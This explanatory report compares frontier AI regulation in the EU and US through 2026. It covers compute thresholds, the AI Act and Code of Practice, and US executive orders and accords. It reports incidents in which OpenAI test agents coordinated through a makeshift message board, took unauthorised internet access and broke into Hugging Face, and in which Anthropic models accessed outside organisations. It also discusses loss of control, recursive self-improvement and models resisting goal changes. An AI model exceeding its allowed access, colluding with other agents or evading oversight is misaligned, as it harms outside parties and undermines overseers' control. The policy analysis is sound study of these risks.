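# How governments differ in regulating frontier AI, and whether beliefs about superintelligence explain it

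## What is frontier AI, what is superintelligence, and what can a government require?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws, agreements and official practices that governments apply to the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. "General-purpose" means that a system can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images. Governments' approaches differ. As of December 2026, the European Union imposes legal duties and can fine companies that breach them. The United States government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, while some American states have passed their own laws. China regulates services and content through registration, and the United Kingdom tests models but has no frontier AI law. The heads of the leading laboratories talk openly about building machines far more capable than people. It is hard to tell whether beliefs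 about such machines explain the rules, partly because most of the terms in the debate have more than one meaning.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. There is no agreed official definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) groups current definitions by criterion: some use capability relative to other models, some add a judgement of risk, and some use the amount of computation used in training. It also records the view that the term is just hype. The commitments that 16 developers signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 use relative capability, and cover general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes models no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests. Under all of these definitions, a model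 can stop being a frontier model without changing, because a competitor has released a better one.

That is awkward for legislators, who want a threshold that a company can check before it starts work. Laws have therefore usually used training computation, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. The best-known values are 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

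FLOP, a total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a group of computers works. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 in under twelve days.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that compute is attractive to regulate because it is quantifiable and no frontier model can do without it, whereas a model's danger is difficult to assess directly. But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Computation for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a threshold that once caught only frontier models comes to catch many ordinary ones. Developers also need less computation over time for a given result. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,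 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts that gain at about threefold a year, with some estimates near sixfold. At threefold, a performance level that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 roughly two years later, so a newer model can match one that met a 10^26 threshold while falling well below it. Developers now also get more of their improvement from later stages of training and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and a threshold that counts only the initial training misses both.

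### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ on which people it must match and on how much of that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines it as performance at or above the human level on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues require only median human performance on most of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several other definitions, including OpenAI's, which is based on economic impact, and "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

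The differences matter most for timelines, which are estimates of when AGI or some later stage will arrive. The same forecasting review concludes that much of the apparent disagreement over them comes from definitions. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2040 may be predicting the same machines in the same years. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate a definition that fits their own plans and account of the risks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites researchers who claim that AGI has already arrived, and attributes such claims to a term that has too many meanings.

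Superintelligence is AI that, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's much-used wording, "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). A program that beats everyone at one game doesn't qualify. For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. They fix the date because better tools let people do more, so the human standard would otherwise keep changing.

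No regulator could run that test, and its inventors offer it as an aid to intuition because they see intelligence as a continuum with no natural dividing line. Companies use "superintelligence" even more loosely. Microsoft has a programme called "Humanist Superintelligence", and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, increasingly names superintelligence as the goal where he used to name AGI. Some bills define superintelligence by the threat it could pose to human control instead of comparing it with people.

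### Recursive self-improvement and loss of control

The usual account of how AI might move quickly from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, with little human involvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the idea at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better ones and so start an "intelligence explosion".

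Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the modern version. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academic computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. AI systems that can do research amount to a larger and faster research staff. That staff produces better systems, which enlarge the staff again. Against this, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The balance between the two is a number, *r*, the returns to research effort:

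- if *r* < 1, progress fades over time;
- if *r* = 1, it continues at a constant rate;
- if *r* > 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

Estimates of *r* based on past progress in three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. However, Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computation for experiments would block the loop, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it. They also think that productivity gains from automation are still too small to start an explosion, though they expect the gap to narrow. They cite Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI does while people supervise only in broad terms. The share was 1% in March 2026 and had reached 26% by August.

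For a regulator, the important feature of this process is that it takes place inside a company, possibly long before there is a product on sale.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Published definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a low threshold, the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it be extremely costly or impossible, though its glossary uses the slightly milder phrase "no clear path" to regaining control. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and by the loosest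 reading it already covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own safeguards.

An incident in July 2026 was loss of control by the low bar but not by the high one. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on separate cybersecurity tests. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not meet the high bar because the agents did not put themselves beyond recovery. Chan and colleagues expect persistent networks that are beyond recovery only from more capable systems.

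The safety report also distinguishes active loss of control, where a system evades or undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Laws about testing models target the active kind, and a test before release probably can't do much about the passive kind.

### What a government can require

The instruments below run roughly from lightest to heaviest.

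- Voluntary commitment: a company promises to do something, and no law penalises it for failing. The Seoul commitments are an example.
- Published safety framework: a developer writes down which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks consist of conditional pledges, for instance that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, stronger security and monitoring will follow. A law can compel publication and leave the contents to the company.
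- Incident reporting: the developer documents cases in which a system has failed, or someone has misused it, in a potentially harmful way, and tells an authority.
- Outside audit: an independent party checks whether the developer complies with a standard or with its own policies. Chan and colleagues suggest that auditors could work inside some companies, and cite nuclear and banking supervision as models.
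- Government testing: a public body examines the model for dangerous capabilities. It can do so before release, or earlier, before the company puts the model to work internally.
- Licensing: the developer needs permission to train or release a model, and the authority can attach conditions or refuse.
- Prohibition: nobody may build or release the system at all. The "Statement on Superintelligence" of late 2025 asked for this, where an earlier campaign by the same organisation had asked for a pause.

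### Why strictness is not one quantity

A rule can be strict in one respect and lenient in another, so the government furthest down that list is not necessarily the strictest. At least four respects matter.

One difference between rules is whether they are binding, though this is not always clear-cut. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but it exists to help companies comply with the AI Act, which applies to them whether or not they sign the code.

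Rules also differ in scope, meaning whom and what they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish rules on models, on uses of AI and on companies. They favour rules on companies, which a law could identify by their annual spending on AI research, because a model's risks increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power that runs it. They also warn that rules on uses can be just as onerous for developers as rules on models, even though they sound gentler. A threshold alone is very little guide to what a rule requires. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, one of which forbids training above 10^25 FLOP, while two others begin licensing or monitoring at that point.

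Governments can also choose whether a rule applies before or after a model's release. A rule that applies before release can prevent harm that nobody could undo. Release itself is sometimes irreversible, because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies. Waiting until after release lets a government use evidence of what went wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", since early action may be useless or harmful and late action may leave people exposed. Recursive self-improvement makes timing harder still, because a rule that applies only after release would not cover a system that its developer uses solely for its own research.

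*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the computation that developers report. The legal thresholds depend on the companies' own figures. There have also been few external checks so far on whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

Suppose one country legally requires every developer to test its models but employs nobody to look at the results. Another has no such law, but its government scientists examine each major model before release because the companies let them. The first country is stricter in law and covers more developers, but the second probably learns more about the models, as long as the companies keep agreeing. Anyone who ranks the two on a single scale has to decide which of these counts for more.

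### Four beliefs that people run together

"Taking superintelligence seriously" can mean several things, and a person can hold any one of them without the rest.

The most quoted belief is the timeline. The next is risk belief, an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm from advanced AI is. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its potential. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider human extinction through loss of control plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time. A short timeline does not determine risk belief, since someone can expect superintelligence in three years and expect it to go well.

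Another belief concerns whether rules could reduce the risk. Someone who fears catastrophe may still think a given law would miss the dangerous models or do harm of its own. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, but they warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

The remaining belief is about whether a rival will build superintelligence first if a country holds back. Chan and colleagues describe how a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. A person who accepts that may conclude that their country shouldn't slow itself down with domestic rules. But the same prospect might tempt rivals to strike pre-emptively, and Grey and Segerie list racing among the things that make every other AI risk worse, so another person may accept the same premise and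 want a verified international agreement. This belief is the most likely to reverse the effect of the others. An official who expects superintelligence soon and thinks the risk is high might want licensing if no rival is close, but might oppose any delay if one is.

However sincere or alarming these beliefs are, they can explain the differences between governments only if they vary as the rules do. Officials in Brussels, London and Washington deal with largely the same companies and hear largely the same warnings from them. The views of laboratory leaders can therefore explain why the rules differ among the three only if those views carry more weight in one capital than in another, or if officials draw opposite conclusions from them.

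## What does the European Union require of frontier developers?

The European Union regulates frontier models through Chapter V of the AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). Most of the Act concerns how people use AI. It bans a few practices and sets conditions on "high-risk" applications, such as software that screens job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose models regardless of how they are used, and it binds any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office.

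The Act classes the most capable models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". This is often confused with "high-risk", a label the Act applies to applications rather than models. Each label has its own duties, dates and enforcers.

### Which models the rules cover

Chapter V of the AI Act has two tiers of obligations. The lower tier starts at about 10^23 FLOP of training computation for a model that can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Every provider in this tier must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

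The upper tier is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Training runs this large take a lot of planning, so a company will often know before the run finishes.

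A provider can contest the presumption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the provider to argue from the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. This lets it cover efficient models that the compute threshold misses. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

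The threshold catches too many models as well as too few. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would cross it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission says the figure is under review and can change it without reopening the Act. People want it raised for different reasons. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, France and Germany wanted to spare local firms, but Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists most worried about loss of control, also supported a revision. A government's position on the threshold is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks the models are.

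### What a provider must do

Article 55 contains the extra duties for the upper tier. In the wording that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, a provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and document the results;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including risks that stem from the model's development;
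- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These rules are binding, but they don't create a licensing system. A provider tests its own model and, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, can release the model without the Commission's approval.

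The Act is much weaker on models that stay inside a laboratory. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* traces this exclusion through two articles. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law), the duties also shouldn't apply to a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. An AI system that a developer used only to speed up its own research might fit that description. If so, the Act would miss the early stages of recursive self-improvement, unless the mention of "development" in Article 55 covers more than the definition suggests, as the Commission may soon have to argue.

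### The Code of Practice

Article 55 gives very little detail on how to do any of this. That detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request and finished on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), is meant for providers in the upper tier.

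A company that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while one that doesn't must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so even signatories are not automatically presumed to comply. Only formal European technical standards grant that presumption, and until one covers these duties, the Code is the main guide to what the Commission expects.

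OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the Code's signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

A signatory begins by writing a safety framework. For each model it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, and compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has set in advance. It promises to go ahead with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. Four risks are compulsory in every assessment:

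- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of control.

Under loss of control, the Code mentions deception, self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to having goals changed. A developer in Europe therefore has to consider whether its model might escape human direction, even if its executives doubt that this could happen. But the developer also sets the standard for how much of that risk is acceptable.

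The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure in which its model was involved, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The role of outside evaluators was harder to settle. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted independent experts to take part in testing, but Article 55 as adopted doesn't mention them, and a recital treats internal and external testing as alternatives. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) nevertheless called for independent external risk assessments before release, unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final Code calls more narrowly for independent external model evaluations, with two exceptions. A model is exempt if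 it is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process. A company is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the rule more strongly to journalists in Lisbon in November 2026. She called the use of external experts to test very capable models an obligation of the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That is roughly right in practice for signatories, but it is a doubtful reading of the Act itself, and a company that had not signed could dispute it.

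### What the Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the Union amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. This delayed only other parts of the Act, although news reports often called it a delay to the AI Act. Stand-alone high-risk applications, such as those in recruitment or credit scoring, now come under the rules on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI inside regulated products comes under them on 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The amending regulation gives practical reasons for the delay: technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready on time.

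The Omnibus did not change the dates when the frontier rules apply, or the articles on classification, providers' duties and fines for model providers. But it removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice through a further legal act, so the Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

The Omnibus strengthened supervision of the large laboratories in one respect, by making the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model. These would normally include a laboratory's own chatbot. For those systems, the Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and carries higher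 fines than the frontier rules, but it targets a kind of use, regardless of how capable the model is.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can first demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including to its source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For large laboratories the percentage sets the limit, since 3% exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million.

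The European Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, probably on Monday 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who writes as a representative of such providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. The AI Office sent two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese firms were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Press accounts sometimes merge the two sets, which wrongly suggests that the Commission opened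 30 safety inquiries.

By 11 September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had gained access to three outside organisations. That day, a Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. The statement was a warning, and no legal step followed directly from it.

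In mid-October, at a summit in Dublin, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented this as the first test of the rules. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies a second, more specific set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

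Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon are the best evidence so far of how the reporting duty works. She said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which limits the reporting duty, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

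Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of that December, the Commission had not fined either company over the incidents or restricted any of their models.

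Any proceedings would have to address the Act's exclusion for research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing. The companies can point out that the agents were in test environments and that the Act excludes models that have not reached the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest the opposing argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument looks considerably stronger for a model already on sale in the Union than for an internal prototype, because only the model on sale is clearly a general-purpose model under the Act. Whether the Act applies may therefore depend on which models were involved and where they were available. In September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

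Some critics want the Commission to rely less on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their computation use and evaluation results. The AI Office has begun to look for other sources of information by setting up a tool for whistleblowers and appointing a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, but it has not published an evaluation of its own.

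### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted AI by intended purpose, and general-purpose models have no single intended purpose. A legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links the later inclusion of these models to the rapid spread of generative AI.

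The Council, which represents the member states, first discussed general-purpose systems in a draft of November 2021. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the Council had nearly settled on a position that would have applied an adapted version of the high-risk rules to these systems. It was mostly concerned about the supply chain. A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would carry all the legal duties without knowing how the model worked.

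ChatGPT led the Parliament to propose duties for "foundation models" in June 2023, whether or not anyone used them for a high-risk purpose. Providers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. In the final negotiations, France and Germany resisted binding rules on models. The December 2023 agreement kept light duties for all general-purpose models and reserved heavier ones for models with systemic risk, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to separate them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

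The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and by a model's reach in the market. A recital, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, gives examples including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discrimination, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The Act does not use the word "superintelligence", but the same recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models.

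So loss of control was one of many stated reasons, and the recital gives it no priority. The recital attributes these particular concerns to "international approaches", and its wording closely follows two documents from the autumn of 2023: the declaration of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large democracies. The legislators appear to have adopted an international consensus text that was a few weeks old. The Code's drafters, with Bengio as one of the chairs, later made loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Beliefs about very advanced AI probably influenced the Code more than the Act, though recitals record only the reasons that negotiators could agree to print, and some legislators may have had larger fears.

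Virkkunen, the official now in charge of enforcement, said in October 2026 that the industry's warnings about human extinction could be part of its marketing, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. She said the present risks are mainly in cybersecurity, and named biological weapons and terrorism as more serious future risks. She added that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

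## What has the United States government required, and what has it left voluntary?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models, publish safety frameworks or report incidents. Federal policy has come mostly from executive orders, which are instructions from the president to government agencies. A president can issue one without Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. An order can bind private companies only if an existing law gives the president power over them, and most AI orders have not tried to do so.

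### From Biden's reporting rule to the Action Plan

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it had performed in adversarial tests. But the order set no standard that a model had to meet, so a company could report bad results and release the model anyway.

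President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. The idea of a high threshold survived in American state bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces their compute thresholds to Biden's order.

The Trump administration set out its own strategy in America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". It also recommends investing in research on controlling and interpreting AI systems, and calls for the government to be "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models". CSIS found few concrete details on how the administration would do any of this. The plan does not require companies to help the government evaluate these risks.

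The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their developers, who have no legal obligation to take part. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name.

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national AI law. CSIS describes them as a short, seven-part request for Congress to pass a light-touch framework that would displace state AI laws. The recommendations have no force unless Congress acts on them.

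### The response to Mythos

The voluntary approach came under strain in April 2026, when Anthropic began a restricted release of a model called Mythos. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help, an ability as useful to attackers as to the people who maintain the software. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was "studying possibly an executive order" so that future models with significant security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", which, taken literally, describes a licensing system. According to CSIS, this was the first time the administration had explored government review before release.

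The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the order, describes a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may test their models through this process, which identifies the "covered frontier models". Agencies must work with developers on a voluntary framework that gives the government secure early access to those models, so that trusted partners can strengthen their defences.

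Because the cyber benchmark measures hacking ability rather than training computation, a small model could qualify while a much larger one might not. The benchmark won't detect whether a model can help make a biological weapon, and a company that doesn't want to know how its model would score can apparently skip the test.

The order's mandatory parts apply mostly to the government. For example, the Department of Homeland Security must issue binding directives that give federal agencies better access to AI tools for cyber defence. The order also says that nothing in it authorises "any mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

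Meanwhile, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Government scientists can therefore examine models from most of the leading American developers, although no law requires it. The June order does not require developers to keep these agreements, and a company is most likely to regret signing one when it has a troubling model and a competitor close behind.

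On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government issued an export control directive that was far more coercive. It blocked access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen, CSIS reports. Export controls let the government restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Because that power comes from other laws, the June order's licensing clause did not prevent the directive.

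Accounts of the effect differ slightly. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says the government temporarily halted the two models for security reasons and does not mention citizenship. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic could not quickly check who its users were and had to switch the models off for everyone, but that is a guess.

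The directive lasted at most about twelve weeks. In early September, Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* called the controls "brief", which suggests they ended well before then, and reported that no enduring US restriction stopped Anthropic from serving even Chinese customers.

The motive for the directive is harder to establish. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) observed in late June that the White House had not hesitated to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic, despite its commitment to deregulation, and that the company had resisted pressure to remove protections on its technology. The government was therefore already in a dispute with Anthropic, so the directive may not have been based only on how dangerous it judged the models to be.

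Even so, the United States briefly restricted two named frontier models by order. By December 2026, the European Commission had taken no action as strong against Anthropic or OpenAI.

The United States also has binding rules on chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. The administration had loosened the controls in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. These rules determine who abroad can obtain American technology, but they leave American developers free to decide how to test their AI systems.

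### The Carolina Principles

In September 2026 the administration won international support for its general approach. The Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted a two-day meeting of ministers from the G20 group of large economies in Chapel Hill, North Carolina (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). On 2 September the ministers endorsed an American text, the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. It asks governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, work closely with companies when vetting new technology, and take account of the downsides of delay. The principles are non-binding, and G20 leaders were due to consider formally adopting them at a summit in Florida in December.

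Every member endorsed the G20's text on AI regulation, including China, Russia and the European Union, which already has a special regulator for AI. MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* quotes the text as favouring existing sector-specific approaches "where appropriate", with new regulation for whatever those approaches cannot address. The EU can therefore argue that a general-purpose model belongs to no sector and keep its AI Office. At the same meeting, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen supported innovation but warned about a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models, according to InfoCom. Because the text is so flexible, its unanimous endorsement is poor evidence that the governments agree about the risks.

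### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The attacks Virkkunen mentioned included the break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusions by Anthropic's models. The US government's most visible response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

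The document is one page long. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out the controls that each company promises:

- it monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems;
- an internal team checks that this monitoring works;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again;
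- an independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both comply and have their models checked against different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out shared standards. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the Accord is not backed by binding law at the federal level.

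Its coverage is also uneven. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting and did not sign, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. Meta signed the Accord but is not among the five companies CSIS lists as having such agreements.

In the text, the companies and the president acknowledge that the voluntary steps could become legally binding: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They do not say when or on what terms.

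The Accord's title is misleading. Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day, and it tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" as far as the law allows. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) gives the order's full title as "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order also asks for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. The term can therefore refer to an ordinary chatbot in federal documents, so its use there does not show that an official expects machines that far exceed people.

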